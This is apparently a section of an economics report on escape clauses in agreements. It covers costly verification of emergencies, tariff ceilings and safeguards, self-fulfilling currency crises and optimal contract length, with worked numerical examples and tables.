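A partner that cannot see an emergency can sometimes pay to check whether it is real. In the worked example, suppose a check costing 2 always shows whether θ is above 20, and the parties allow suspension only if the check confirms that it is. Nobody gains from a false claim, and the joint gain is 0.1 × (25 − 6 − 2) = 1.7 per period, compared with 1.4 from burning a price of 5 and 1.9 from paying the partner for the harm. Burning would be better if the check cost more than 5, and a clause that relied on the check would be worse than a rigid promise if it cost more than 19.

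### Checking only bad news

Economists call this approach costly state verification. It began with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which explains why companies issue bonds that pay a fixed amount however well the business does, and why insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. In its model, only the borrower sees how much a project has earned, and the lender must pay to learn the true figure. Their contract states in advance which results lead to a check and how much the borrower then pays.

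The payment must be the same for all results that nobody checks, because the borrower would otherwise report whichever one carried the lowest payment. After a check, the borrower must pay less than this fixed amount, even counting the cost of the check, or it would have no reason to ask for one. Townsend shows that the best contract requires a check only when the result is below some cutoff. A firm that owes 40 and earns 30 might pay 20 after a check costing 5. A firm that earns 70 would also prefer those terms, but the check would reveal its true earnings. On this reading, debt is the fixed payment and bankruptcy is the check. An escape clause with a check has the same structure, with the promised service in place of the fixed payment.

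Townsend also found that random checks can leave both parties better off than checking every claim. In the worked example, suppose the partner pays for the checks, and a party caught in a false claim must provide the service and pay a fine. If the parties check half of all claims, a party with a temptation of 5 has an even chance of gaining 5 from a false claim, so a fine of 5 deters it. The expected cost of checking falls to 1 per claim, and the joint gain rises to 1.8.

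If the fine were unlimited, the parties could check almost no claims and get close to 1.9. But a party will leave the agreement if the fine is too high. When δ is 0.9, a caught party would pay at most about 23, so the parties must check at least 18 percent of claims.

| Rule for suspending | Joint gain per obligation per period |
|---|---|
| Pay the partner 6 | 1.9 |
| Check 18% of claims, with a fine of 23 | 1.86 |
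| Check half of claims, with a fine of 5 | 1.8 |
| Check every claim | 1.7 |
| Burn 5 | 1.4 |
| Never suspend | 0 |

These schemes depend on the partner carrying out the checks. Once the rule works, every claim is genuine, so the partner would prefer to skip the checks and save the 2. If it does, false claims return.

### A cap with a checked exit

The delegation models described earlier favour a cap, but they assume that nobody can check how much freedom a party needs. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, allow a check at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a cap plus an escape clause. A party may do as it likes up to the cap. A party that the cap constrains severely enough may request a check and then take the efficient action, which is still less than it would choose for itself.

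Many real rules allow exceptions when the need for them can be verified. Division managers can submit documents to request spending above their limit, and some pension plans let savers withdraw money early if they can prove special circumstances. Germany's budget rule once had an exception for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 the wording has been easier to check, as it requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control. Parliament must also approve the exception together with a plan to pay down the extra debt.

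Checks let parties with great needs get the right amount. They also stop parties with modest needs from passing themselves off as needy, so the cap on what they can take can be tighter. But it is never best to check everyone, however little the checks cost, because letting those with the smallest needs take a small amount unchecked saves the cost of checking them.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016), the working-paper version, gives an example of what changes when checks cost more. To illustrate with figures chosen for this report, suppose that departments need budgets spread evenly between 50 and 150, and each wants 12 more than it needs. Head office's loss is half the square of the gap between a department's budget and its need. Without checks, the best cap is 138 and the average loss is 60.5. If a check costs 50, head office can set the cap at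 60 and check every department that needs more than 70. The average loss, including the cost of checking, then falls to 43.3.

If a check costs 80, this rule is worse than the plain cap, but head office can still gain by checking only requests in the middle. Departments can spend up to 74, or between 122 and 138, without a check, but need one to spend between 74 and 122. This restrains departments with modest needs without the cost of checking those with the largest. For example, a department that needs 80 would like 92, but it settles for 74 because 122 is even further from what it wants. Only departments that need between 86 and 110 ask for a check, and the average loss is 53.8.

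This works only if head office is willing to act against its own interest. A department that needs 105 and would like 117 can take 122 unchecked, so head office has to offer it at least 112 after a check, even though it now knows that 105 is enough. Head office must also refuse to help the department that needs 80 if it asks for a check, although head office and the department would then both prefer a budget of 80.

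Halac and Yared prove, under a mild condition on preferences, that if the principal cannot commit to such wasteful outcomes, the cap with an escape clause is best whenever any checking is worthwhile. They think a company's head office usually cannot make this commitment. But a principal that cannot turn anyone away will receive too many requests. It may then want the check to burden the party that asks, whereas a principal with full commitment would impose no burden.

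In the worked example, checking only the middle cases is never worthwhile. Halac and Yared show that if a party wants as much as it can get whatever its circumstances, the best rule with checks always combines a cap with an escape clause and treats everyone below the cutoff the same. The example meets this condition because a party gains from suspending in every period.

### Ceilings and safeguards in trade

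*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) applies the idea to tariffs. In the model, a government may charge any tariff up to its ceiling, and it can exceed the ceiling if it pays the cost of proving that it is under strong political pressure. In practice, governments must conduct an investigation before they impose a safeguard. The investigation is slow and expensive and can itself lead to a dispute.

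A higher ceiling means fewer investigations because fewer governments need to exceed it, but governments below the ceiling choose tariffs that are too high for the world as a whole. This matters most for a country with market power, meaning that its tariff pushes down the prices foreign exporters receive. A small importer has little influence on those prices, so its preferred tariff is close to the efficient one and it can safely have more freedom.

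The formulas in the paper give a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that political pressure γ is spread evenly between 1 and 1.4, and that foreign producers supply three times as much per head as domestic ones at any given price. If checks are impossible, the best ceilings are:

| Importer's share of the two economies | Best tariff ceiling | How often the tariff is below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
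| 10% | 20% | 67% of the time |
| 20% | 14% | 25% of the time |
| 25% or more | 11% | Never |

Now suppose checks are cheap enough to be worth using whenever pressure is in the upper half of its range. For a country with a quarter of the market, the best ceiling falls from 11 percent to about 5 percent, and the country proves its case half the time. Beshkar and Bond show more generally that cheaper checks never raise the best ceiling.

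The best agreement can switch abruptly from one kind of flexibility to the other. When all levels of pressure are equally likely and a government's preferred tariff moves closer to the efficient one as pressure rises, the best agreement offers either room to set tariffs below the ceiling or an exit subject to a check, but not both. It should allow fewer checks than governments would request, because a government asking for a higher tariff ignores the harm to exporters. Beshkar and Bond compare this limit to the WTO's requirement of "serious" injury.

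Beshkar and Bond's tariff data cover 416,156 combinations of country and product across 106 WTO members. In 2007, 54 percent of these combinations had a tariff below the ceiling, but they accounted for only 22 percent of imports. Governments adopted safeguards for only 0.16 percent of the combinations between 1995 and 2010. The next table compares products for which a country has little market power (the 5th percentile) with those for which it has a lot (the 95th), using two measures of market power.

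| Measure of market power | Tariff below the ceiling: little → much power | Safeguard used: little → much power |
|---|---|---|
| Response of foreign supply to price | 81% → 67% | 0.2% → 0.7% |
| Country's share of world imports | 89% → 59% | 0.05% → 1% |

Both patterns fit the model. Bigger economies also have fewer tariffs below their ceilings and are more likely to have used a safeguard at least once.

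Causation is harder to establish because low ceilings might increase a country's measured market power. Beshkar and Bond address this with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that uses only the variation in market power that comes from conditions in the rest of the world. The effect of market power on ceilings remains, but they do not report the same test for safeguards. Large countries may also use safeguards more because they can afford a trade agency to investigate them. But developed countries were less likely to have used a safeguard than other countries of the same economic size, which is evidence against this explanation.

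The study does not measure the cost of checking, so it provides little evidence about it. Beshkar and Bond cite a finding that countries with antidumping laws tend to have lower ceilings, and such laws plausibly make checks cheaper. The model assumes that checks reveal political pressure, but WTO investigations look for a surge in imports and injury to an industry. These are probably related, since declining industries probably lobby hardest.

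### When the arbiter makes mistakes

No real check is perfect. Suppose that the arbiter in the worked example wrongly accepts one false claim in five. A party with a temptation of 5 then has a 20 percent chance of gaining 5, which is worth 1. A fine of 1.25 on rejected claims deters it, because it would pay this fine 80 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 1. In general, if a share x of false claims passes, the fine must be at least

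5x / (1 − x).

If x is 0.5, the fine rises to 5. If the claimant has to pay the 2 for the check, no fine is needed as long as x is at most 0.4, because a false claim would cost the claimant at least as much as it could gain. If the arbiter accepts every genuine claim, nobody ever pays the fine and the joint gain is still 1.7.

Rejecting genuine claims does more damage. Suppose the arbiter also rejects one genuine claim in ten, the partner pays for the check and receives the fine, and δ is 0.9. A party whose genuine claim is rejected must provide the service despite the emergency and also pay 1.25. If its temptation is above about 21.6, it does better by suspending anyway and letting the agreement end. Most wrongly rejected parties would do this, and the agreement would last about 60 periods on average.

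The parties can prevent this by letting a party whose claim is rejected suspend anyway if it pays 5 that no one receives. A party with a real emergency would pay, but one with an ordinary temptation would not. The joint gain would be about 1.65, and the agreement would survive.

These mistakes also make it important for an arbiter to stick to its rules. If the fine deters every false claim, every claim the arbiter rejects is genuine, so a sympathetic arbiter would waive the fine. But if parties expected that, they would start making false claims. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva 2020) shows more generally that commitment can help when evidence is imperfect. Earlier work had found that a decision-maker gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance when the other side wants the same thing in all circumstances, but that result relies on perfectly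 accurate evidence.

Halac and Yared expect their results to hold if checks are accurate enough, but they have not proved it. A check that reveals nothing has the same effect as a burned price. In the worked example, if the claimant paid 2 for such a check, the joint gain would be −0.73, the same as with a burned price of 2.

Beshkar's theory of retaliation relies much less on the arbiter, because the tribunal in his model need not know whether the emergency is real. Beshkar and Bond therefore group his model with those that keep governments honest through compensation rather than verification.

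### Courts that fill gaps

A court may also have to decide what the agreement means. In *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*, Maggi and Staiger (2011) observe that economists usually treat disputes as a matter of enforcement, yet most WTO disputes seem to concern vague provisions or matters the agreement does not address. In their 2014 lecture slides, *Rules, Disputes and Renegotiation*, they note that the WTO agreement is 24,000 pages long and still far from complete.

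Maggi and Staiger distinguish three roles for a court: interpreting a vague term, filling a gap, and modifying a clear obligation by granting an exception. A court that can grant exceptions can supply an escape clause that nobody wrote. If a hearing in the worked example cost 2 and always found the truth, a rigid promise with such a court would yield the same 1.7 as a written clause with a check. *On the Role and Design of Dispute Settlement Procedures* (2008), their earlier working paper, therefore treats the wording of the contract and the powers of the court as a single design problem.

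Deciding when to check a claim also involves deciding whether rulings should set a precedent. A precedent could avoid a second hearing on the same question, but later claimants would also learn from it what evidence the court accepts, which could make false claims easier to prepare.

Many disputes never reach a ruling. *Trade Disputes and Settlement* (Maggi and Staiger, 2018) models governments that can renegotiate but cannot verify the facts perfectly. They may settle early, obey a ruling, or make a new deal after one. Data on GATT and WTO disputes support a key prediction of the model. If both sides expect to settle, a party with a weak claim may get some relief without having to prove it.

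### Checking the emergency or checking the payment

The institution in Rosendorff and Milner's model only confirms that the suspending government has paid. A payment is public and leaves little to argue about, so confirming it is much easier than verifying an emergency, which requires a definition, evidence and a judge whom both sides trust.

But an institution that checks only whether a party has paid needs the right price. Suppose ordinary temptations in the worked example turn out to range up to 7 instead of 5. At a burned price of 5, parties would suspend in some ordinary periods, and the joint gain would drop from 1.4 to about 0.11. With a reliable check costing 2, the joint gain would remain 1.7. Compensation of 6 would also still work.

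The two institutions require about the same patience. The discount factor must be at least 0.63 with the check, 0.65 with the burned price, and 0.66 with compensation. In each case, the agreement must be valuable enough to keep a party with a temptation of 5 from taking that gain and abandoning the agreement.

An agreement can also let a party choose between proving its emergency and burning money. Suppose that the party can prove only half of its emergencies. If a check is the only way out, the joint gain is at most 0.85, and the party may break the agreement in an emergency that it cannot prove. If the only way out is to burn 5, the gain is 1.4. If the party may either prove its emergency at a cost of 2 or burn 5, the gain is 0.1 × (25 − 6 − 3.5) = 1.55. WTO safeguards combine the two differently, since a government that proves its case is protected from retaliation only for the first three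 years.

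## How can an escape clause bring on the crisis it was written for?

The more people expect a government to devalue its fixed exchange rate, the more it gains by doing so, whereas in the worked example a party's temptation does not depend on what its partner expects. Obstfeld (1991) showed in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that the same penalty for devaluing can therefore lead to either rare or almost constant devaluations.

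### A rule with an exception

Workers and employers set wages in advance, based on the prices they expect. In a small country that takes foreign prices as given, a devaluation raises domestic prices, so wages buy less and firms hire more people. This tempts the government to devalue by surprise. Because people expect it to do so, it faces the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. A promise never to devalue removes the expected inflation, but it stops the government from using a devaluation to help in a severe slump.

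Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, proposed combining a simple, verifiable rule with discretion. They argued that nobody has enough experience of rare shocks to write the right response into a rule, and that waiting to gain that experience would be costly.

In Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but keeps the power to override the banker at a cost to itself. In ordinary times the banker ignores the government. After a large shock, the government would rather bear that cost than accept the policy the banker prefers, so the banker moves policy toward what the government wants, just far enough to prevent an override.

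In an invented example, X is the inflation that would restore full employment after a shock. The government wants to allow 75 percent of X and the banker 50 percent. Overriding the banker is costly enough that the government tolerates inflation up to one point below what it wants. The banker can therefore allow the rate it prefers until X reaches 4 percent, where it allows 2 percent and the government wants 3. If X is 8 percent, the banker prefers 4 and the government 6, so the banker allows 5. The government never overrides the banker, because the threat is enough to make the banker allow more inflation.

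Britain and New Zealand have clauses of this kind. The British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and New Zealand's government can override its central bank in a crisis. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that nobody can say precisely which circumstances are extreme, so an opportunistic government may use the power too freely. Lohmann's scheme also requires that the government can pick a banker with exactly the right preferences, and that people trust the government not to interfere in ordinary times.

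Mihov and Sibert would rely on a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation. Others would like to inflate but hide this when they are new, because a reputation for toughness makes a later surprise more effective. After a large enough shock, the reputation is no longer worth protecting, and they vote to inflate. The committee therefore responds mainly to large shocks even without a written escape clause, and the penalty for inflating is the lost reputation.

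A government can also choose a commitment that is more or less damaging to break. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) compares commitments ranging from a loose announcement to replacing the national currency with the dollar. A stronger commitment lowers expected inflation, but breaking it when a large shock arrives does the government more harm. In the model, the reduction in expected inflation is proportional to how likely the public thinks it is that the government would mind breaking its word. Governments with the worst records therefore gain least from a strong commitment, and they may be able to make one only when they no longer need it.

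### When a government devalues

Obstfeld supposes that a government decides in each period whether to devalue, at a price p that falls on the policymaker and not on the country. Examples are a loss of political standing, or a salary cut that goes to the public budget. Let d be the devaluation, dᵉ the devaluation people expected when they set wages, and s a shock to employment, which is positive when it destroys jobs. Let k be the surprise devaluation that would bring employment up to the government's target in a normal period. The government wants to minimise

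(k + s + dᵉ − d)² + wd²,

where the first term measures the shortfall in employment and w is the weight it puts on avoiding inflation. Once it devalues, the best it can do is to close a fixed share of the shortfall:

d = λ(k + s + dᵉ), with λ = 1/(1 + w).

Doing so reduces its loss by λ(k + s + dᵉ)². It devalues if this is more than p, which happens when the shock is larger than

s̄ = √(p/λ) − k − dᵉ.

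This threshold falls by one point for every point of devaluation that people expect. When people expect a larger devaluation, wages are higher and, if the exchange rate holds, so is unemployment. A smaller shock is then enough to justify devaluing.

Expectations in turn depend on the threshold. If q is the probability that the shock exceeds s̄, and m the average size of the shocks that do, then people who understand the government expect a devaluation of

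dᵉ = λq(k + m) / (1 − λq).

A lower threshold lets the government respond to more shocks but raises expected inflation in every period. Society can find the threshold that balances the two, calculate the expected devaluation that goes with it, and choose the p that makes the government use that threshold. But several pairs of s̄ and dᵉ may satisfy both equations at the same p, which economists call multiple equilibria.

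Suppose k is 1.5 percent, λ is 0.9, and shocks range from −3 to 3 percent, with small ones the most likely. The best plan is to devalue when the shock exceeds 1.44 percent, which happens in 13.5 percent of periods and leads people to expect a devaluation of 0.48 percent. The price that should bring this about is

p = 0.9 × (1.5 + 1.44 + 0.48)² ≈ 10.5.

If people instead expect an average devaluation of 1.75 percent, the threshold drops to 0.17 percent and the government devalues in 44.6 percent of periods. The average devaluation is then 1.75 percent, so the expectation proves correct even though the economy and the exit price are the same.

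### One price, several outcomes

Obstfeld calculated four cases, setting p in each at the level that should produce the best threshold. His measure of loss is the proportion by which the standard deviation of the shocks would have to grow to make a government with perfect commitment equally badly off. A loss of 0 is ideal, and a loss of 1 means the standard deviation would have to double. He reported some of the probabilities below, and the others follow from his formulas.

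| Case | Outcome | Devalues if the shock exceeds | Probability of devaluing | Expected devaluation | Loss | Loss under a rigid peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: k = 0.75%, λ = 0.5 | Only one | 0.63% | 31% | 0.4% | 0.256 | 0.414 |
| 2: k = 0.75%, λ = 0.9 | Intended | 0.49% | 35% | 0.96% | 1.365 | 2.162 |
| | Other | −0.06% | 52% | 1.5% | 1.504 | 2.162 |
| 3: k = 1.5%, λ = 0.9 | Intended | 1.44% | 13.5% | 0.48% | 1.902 | 2.162 |
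| | Other | 0.17% | 44.6% | 1.75% | 2.653 | 2.162 |
| 4: k = 1.5%, λ = 0.75 | Intended | 1.45% | 13.3% | 0.39% | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| | Second | −1.23% | 83% | 3.0% | 2.402 | 1.000 |
| | Third | −2.56% | 99% | 4.4% | 3.291 | 1.000 |

In case 1 the escape clause works as its designers intend and does better than a freely floating currency, whose loss is 0.323. Even the worse outcome is better than a rigid peg in case 2, but not in case 3, where a country that fears that outcome might prefer to make devaluation prohibitively expensive. Case 4 surprised Obstfeld because its worst outcome is hardly better than a floating currency, with a loss of 3.359, even though its government is less inclined to devalue than the one in case 3. Negative thresholds in the table mean that the government devalues even when the shock is mildly favourable.

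In cases 2 and 3, his equations also allow a worse outcome that he does not list. If people in case 3 expect a devaluation of 13.5 percent, employment is so low that the government devalues whatever the shock, by 13.5 percent on average. The loss is then about 10.7, the same as without a peg. The outcome with an expected devaluation of 1.75 percent is better understood as a tipping point. If expectations rise 0.1 points above it, the government's average devaluation rises by about 0.15 points, which justifies still higher expectations. If expectations fall below it, they drift back to 0.48 percent.

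How likely these cases are depends mainly on λ. Obstfeld imagines a fairly tough government that would accept three years of unemployment two points above normal to cut inflation permanently by one point. This implies a λ of about 0.74, close to case 4, if k is zero. He notes that if k is 1 percent, the same behaviour implies a λ of about 0.5, and at that value his equations give only one outcome. His examples prove that a correctly calculated price can fail, but they are weaker evidence that it would usually fail.

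### Leaving a margin

A higher price for devaluing can sometimes rule out the bad outcomes. In case 4, an increase of about 9 percent is enough. The government then devalues in about 9 percent of periods, and the loss rises only from 0.867 to about 0.876. In case 3, no useful price is high enough. The price would have to rise from 10.5 to above 130 before people could be sure that the government would not devalue all the time. But once the price passes about 18, no shock is bad enough to justify paying it when people trust the peg. At any price between 18 and 130, the government either never devalues or always does, depending on what people believe.

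Obstfeld doubts that anyone knows an economy well enough to make such calculations. For the same reason, he also rejected penalties that rise with the size of the devaluation.

Boinet (2001), in *How to avoid self-fulfilling crises*, suggests that the government, which bears the political cost, should still decide whether to devalue, but that a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does should decide by how much. People who expect a smaller devaluation ask for smaller wage increases, so the government has less reason to devalue. With figures from a later version of Obstfeld's model, the bad outcome disappears if the banker's weight on inflation is about 0.2 and the government's is 0.15. The government still devalues in almost a third of periods, but only after bad enough shocks.

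Boinet points out that a higher exit cost seems to have an ambiguous effect in these models, because it makes devaluation less likely in the good outcome and more likely in the bad one. If the bad outcome is a tipping point, however, a higher cost helps protect the peg, because people must then expect a larger devaluation before it collapses.

The same thing can happen in the worked example if a party changes its behaviour when it expects its partner to suspend often. Suppose that a party expecting suspensions in more than a fifth of periods relies less on its partner, and that this makes the service 1 more expensive to provide. (Assume that its precautions save it about as much as they cost.) Ordinary temptations then run from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5. At a burned price of 5, there are two outcomes:

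| What the parties expect | How often they suspend | Joint gain per obligation per period |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension in emergencies only | 10% | 1.4 |
| Frequent suspension | 28% | −0.49 |

Either expectation proves correct if the parties hold it, and the second leaves them worse off than a rigid promise, which yields 0. A price of 6 removes the second outcome, because no ordinary temptation exceeds it even when the parties are wary of each other. It lowers their payoff by 0.1 per period in the good outcome. The earlier calculation set the price at 5, the largest ordinary temptation, which is correct only if temptation does not depend on what the partner expects. Here it does, so the price also has to deter the temptations that suspicion would create.

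### Does a worsening economy fix the date of a crisis?

In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, Krugman (1996) accepts that governments weigh unemployment against the political damage from devaluing but doubts that this makes crises arbitrary. In his model, the government's loss from holding the peg is (ag + bdᵉ)². Here g is the gap between the exchange rate it would choose freely and the one it has promised, dᵉ is expected devaluation, which adds to the loss by raising interest rates, and a and b are positive constants. The government abandons the peg when this loss exceeds p, the political damage from devaluing.

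Let a and b be 1 and p be 36. If nobody expects a devaluation, the government does not devalue as long as g is below 6. If everybody expects one, dᵉ equals g, and the government devalues once g is above 3. When g is between 3 and 6, the government therefore devalues only if people expect it to.

Now suppose everybody can see the gap widening steadily and knows it will reach 6 in December. In November investors expect a devaluation, so the government has to give up in November. Investors can work this out in October, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date back to the day the gap passes 3. The crisis therefore comes as soon as an attack can succeed. Krugman reached the same conclusion in 1979 about governments that run out of foreign currency reserves. He argues that the newer models produce several outcomes only because they leave out predictable worsening.

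If the economy may recover, the range of gaps where a crisis is possible but not certain narrows without disappearing. Suppose the gap widens in the next period with probability r and shrinks otherwise. An attack is then certain once the gap exceeds 6 / (1 + r). If r is 0.5, that range runs from 3 to 4, and an attack is certain above 4.

Speculators may also be unsure of the exit price. If p is equally likely to be 9 or 36, an attack comes when the gap reaches 2. A government with the lower price gives in, but one with the higher price holds on, and speculation dies down until the decisive attack at a gap of 3. Krugman thinks Sweden went through this in 1992, when it beat off an attack in September with extremely high interest rates and then let the krona float in November. An observer who knew only about November might wrongly conclude that an attack in September would have succeeded. Such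 failed attacks can be rational, because speculators have no other way to discover a hidden exit price.

The timing argument depends on which expectations hurt the government. In a comment published with the paper, Timothy Kehoe pointed out that in Obstfeld's model the damage comes from what people expected earlier about today. Certainty about a devaluation tomorrow then changes nothing today, and several outcomes remain possible until the last period. If today's expectations about tomorrow matter just as much, and p is again 36, two outcomes are possible when the gap is between 2 and 6. Certainty about a devaluation tomorrow narrows that range to between 2 and 3.

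Obstfeld replied to Krugman that the gap depends partly on past expectations. If workers expected a devaluation last year, their wages are higher and the country is less competitive, so the exchange rate the government would like is lower today. Expecting a devaluation also raises interest on public debt, which has the same effect. Expectations therefore help cause the worsening that Krugman takes as his starting point.

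Obstfeld's *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995) describes an economy in which high unemployment makes a crisis possible. A crisis won't happen if the economy is very healthy and is certain if it is very weak, but in between the outcome depends on what people expect. Krugman's model with an uncertain future has the same middle range, so the two economists disagree less than their titles suggest. The practical question is how wide that range is.

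### When speculators see slightly different things

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 1998 that the middle range exists only because the models assume everybody knows exactly the same facts. A simplified version of their argument follows.

Let z, the government's strength, be the share of speculators that must attack to make it abandon the peg. Attacking costs 1 and pays 4 if the peg falls, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25 percent. If everybody knows that z is 0.5, two outcomes are possible, because each speculator attacks if the others do and stays out if they stay out.

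Now suppose that each speculator has a private estimate of z with a small error. Those with low estimates attack. Consider the speculator whose estimate makes them just willing to do so. They cannot tell whether most others have lower estimates or higher ones, so any share of attackers between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The chance that the share exceeds z is then 1 − z, and the speculator is indifferent when

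1 − z = 0.25.

The peg therefore falls if z is below 0.75 and survives if z is above it, however small the errors are. Speculators with very low estimates of z attack regardless of what others do, which makes attacking attractive to those with slightly higher estimates, and so on up to 0.75.

This restores the link between the exit price and the outcome. A higher price protects some pegs by making the government stronger, and making attacks more expensive protects some too. But the unique outcome can be a bad one. A government with a z of 0.5, which could have kept its peg indefinitely if nobody had attacked, now loses it for certain. The result also requires private information to matter. If a published figure shows everyone precisely how strong the government is, speculators again know what the others know, and both outcomes become possible again.

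### The European crises of 1992 and 1993

The European crises made these questions urgent. Most of the countries involved belonged to the Exchange Rate Mechanism, and Sweden had tied its currency to the same system. Germany was borrowing to pay for reunification, and its central bank kept interest rates high to prevent inflation. The other countries had to match those rates to hold their currencies steady, even though their economies were sinking into recession.

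Krugman concluded that the crises in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain had ordinary causes. He found that all five countries had reason to want lower interest rates and a weaker currency. Unemployment was rising, and inflation was low or falling. Prices in Italy, Spain and Sweden had been rising faster than in Germany, so their goods were becoming less competitive. Several economists, including Krugman in 1990, had predicted that the system would break up.

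Investors, however, did not demand noticeably higher interest rates from these countries until the summer of 1992. Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff took this as a sign that the attacks were unlikely events, set off by a chance trigger. Krugman explains the delay by saying that the markets were short-sighted, and he admits that this damages his own theory too. Obstfeld points out in his comment that investors who miss what economists can see are unlikely to reason backwards from a future collapse. Bad political news could also explain the timing. Danish voters rejected the treaty on monetary union in June, and French voters only narrowly approved it in September.

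The countries that withstood the crisis are the best evidence for Obstfeld's side. After further attacks in the summer of 1993, the members of the system widened the bands within which currencies could move. France, Belgium and Denmark could then let their currencies fall a long way. The currencies dipped, but by 1995 they had lost little against the German mark. If these governments had wanted to devalue, they would probably have used the wider bands to do so. Norway is harder for Krugman to explain. It gave up its peg in December 1992 despite a trade surplus, a government with more assets than debts, and a forecast of recovery. But it also had weak banks and much higher unemployment than a few years earlier.

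In 1997, Olivier Jeanne tried to test for this statistically, using a model in which the probability of devaluation depends both on the economy and on people's beliefs about that probability. He applied it to the French franc in the crisis of 1992–93 and found some evidence of self-fulfilling speculation. Peter Garber, in another comment on Krugman's paper, described a limit of such tests. Investors' behaviour looks the same whether they expect a government to change its policy or are reacting to one another. A sudden loss of confidence that the economic figures do not explain may therefore have a cause that the figures leave out.

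Kehoe thought the clearest case was Mexico in 1994–95. During 1994 the government had replaced much of its peso debt with short-term debt tied to the dollar, which was cheaper. After the devaluation in December, investors feared that the government could not repay, and in three auctions it sold only $143 million of the $1.5 billion of these bonds on offer. Without new loans, default seemed inevitable, so the fear was reasonable, but it would have been groundless if investors had kept lending. In the model Kehoe describes, a government with little debt, or with debt that falls due over many years, is not exposed to such a panic because it never needs to borrow much at once.

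## How long should a commitment last before it is reopened?

Costly escape clauses work poorly in emergencies that never end, so negotiators may also give an agreement an end date, after which the parties negotiate new terms or part ways. A shorter term adds flexibility, but it requires more negotiation and gives the parties less reason to invest in the deal.

### A square-root rule

Much of the theory began with wage contracts and builds on Gray's *On Indexation and Contract Length* (1978). According to Wallace's *Essays on Labor Contract Duration* (1987), most of these models balance a fixed cost of each negotiation against a cost that grows with uncertainty and contract length.

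In a simple version, reopening the agreement costs R, and terms that are t periods old cost the parties v × t per period because they no longer fit. With a term of T periods, the average cost per period is

R/T + vT/2,

which is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

T = √(2R/v).

If R is 8 and v is 1, the best term is 4 periods and the average cost is 4. If circumstances change four times as fast (v = 4), the best term falls to 2 periods and the average cost rises to 8. Moderate mistakes in the term do little harm. With v at 1, a term of 2 or 8 periods raises the average cost from 4 to 5.

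The parties could also reopen the agreement when it stops fitting, rather than on a fixed date. *Contract adjustment under uncertainty* (2005) considers a contract in which either side may demand a new payment at any time, at a cost to both. This approach can greatly reduce losses. Suppose the gap between the terms and what the parties would now agree drifts at random, and that the loss is the square of the gap and averages v × t as before. With R at 8 and v at 1, if the parties reopen whenever the gap reaches about 2.6, the average loss, including the cost of reopening, is only 2.3 per period, and the terms last nearly 7 periods on average. But this works only if both parties can see the gap, whereas a fixed date doesn't depend on what either party reports.

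Harris and Holmstrom (1987), in *On the Duration of Agreements*, explain limited terms by the cost of acquiring information about current conditions. Because this information is expensive, the borrower and lender in their model sign for several periods at a time, but not indefinitely.

### Expiry or a priced exit

Expiry does not help with the brief emergencies in the worked example. If the parties renew a rigid promise every four periods, they still have to provide the service in an emergency that comes between renewals. If they leave every fourth period free of obligations, they lose 1.25 in that period, or about 0.31 per period on average, because most temptations then are ordinary. A burned price of 5 gains them 1.4. Frequent renegotiation does not help either, because the partner still cannot see whether an emergency is real.

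Lasting changes that both sides can see are different. Suppose that in each period an obligation has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanently obsolete, with a temptation of 25 from then on and a harm of 6. If a court enforces a rigid promise, each obsolete obligation wastes 19 per period. With a burned exit price of 5, the party suspends every time and wastes only 5. If reopening costs 2 per obligation, the square-root rule gives:

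| Terms between negotiations | v | Best term | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid promise | 0.95 | About 2 periods | 1.9 |
| Burned exit price of 5 | 0.25 | 4 periods | 1.0 |

An exit price therefore lets the parties negotiate half as often. This matters if renegotiation costs more than using an escape clause, as Rosendorff and Milner believe.

A reopening date also gives a party with an obsolete obligation a reason to keep paying instead of breaking the agreement. If δ is 0.9 and the party expects the next negotiation to bring terms worth 2 per period, it will pay the price of 5 as long as that negotiation is at most about 22 periods away.

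Evidence from natural gas also suggests that contracts should be shorter when exit is badly priced. American price controls stopped buyers from competing for gas on price, so they competed on other terms, for example by promising to pay for gas they did not take. Crocker and Masten (1988), in *Mitigating Contractual Hazards*, found that the resulting distortions significantly raised the cost of being bound by a long agreement and shortened the contracts. The evidence comes from one heavily regulated industry, but the mechanism should apply wherever something other than the parties' interests sets the price of exit.

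### Protecting investment

A long commitment protects a party that invests in reliance on it. Guriev and Kvasov (2005), in *Contracting on Time*, study a seller who can spend money to make a service cheaper to provide and more valuable to the buyer. At some random moment the buyer will find a better supplier. The buyer has all the bargaining power, so without a contract it would take every gain from the seller's investment, and the seller would invest nothing.

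Suppose that an extra investment saves the seller s per month and is worth a × s per month to the buyer, and that the relationship will last 1/λ months on average. Ignoring discounting and wear, the investment is worth (1 + a)s/λ to the two together. A contract with a fixed term of T months gives the seller sT, even if the buyer leaves early, because the buyer must then buy out the remaining months. The seller invests the right amount if

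T = (1 + a)/λ.

If the relationship will last 12 months on average and a is 0.5, the best term is 18 months. A shorter term leads to too little investment, and a longer one leads to too much because the seller ignores the chance that the buyer will soon have no use for the improvements.

But this contract gives the right incentive only on the day the parties sign it. A month later it has 17 months left, and the seller invests too little. The parties would have to replace it constantly with a new 18-month contract. They can avoid this with an evergreen contract, which has no end date but which the buyer may terminate after giving notice. The seller is then protected for the whole relationship and the notice period, so the right notice is

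τ = a/λ,

or 6 months in the example. The notice is shorter than the fixed term by exactly the expected length of the relationship.

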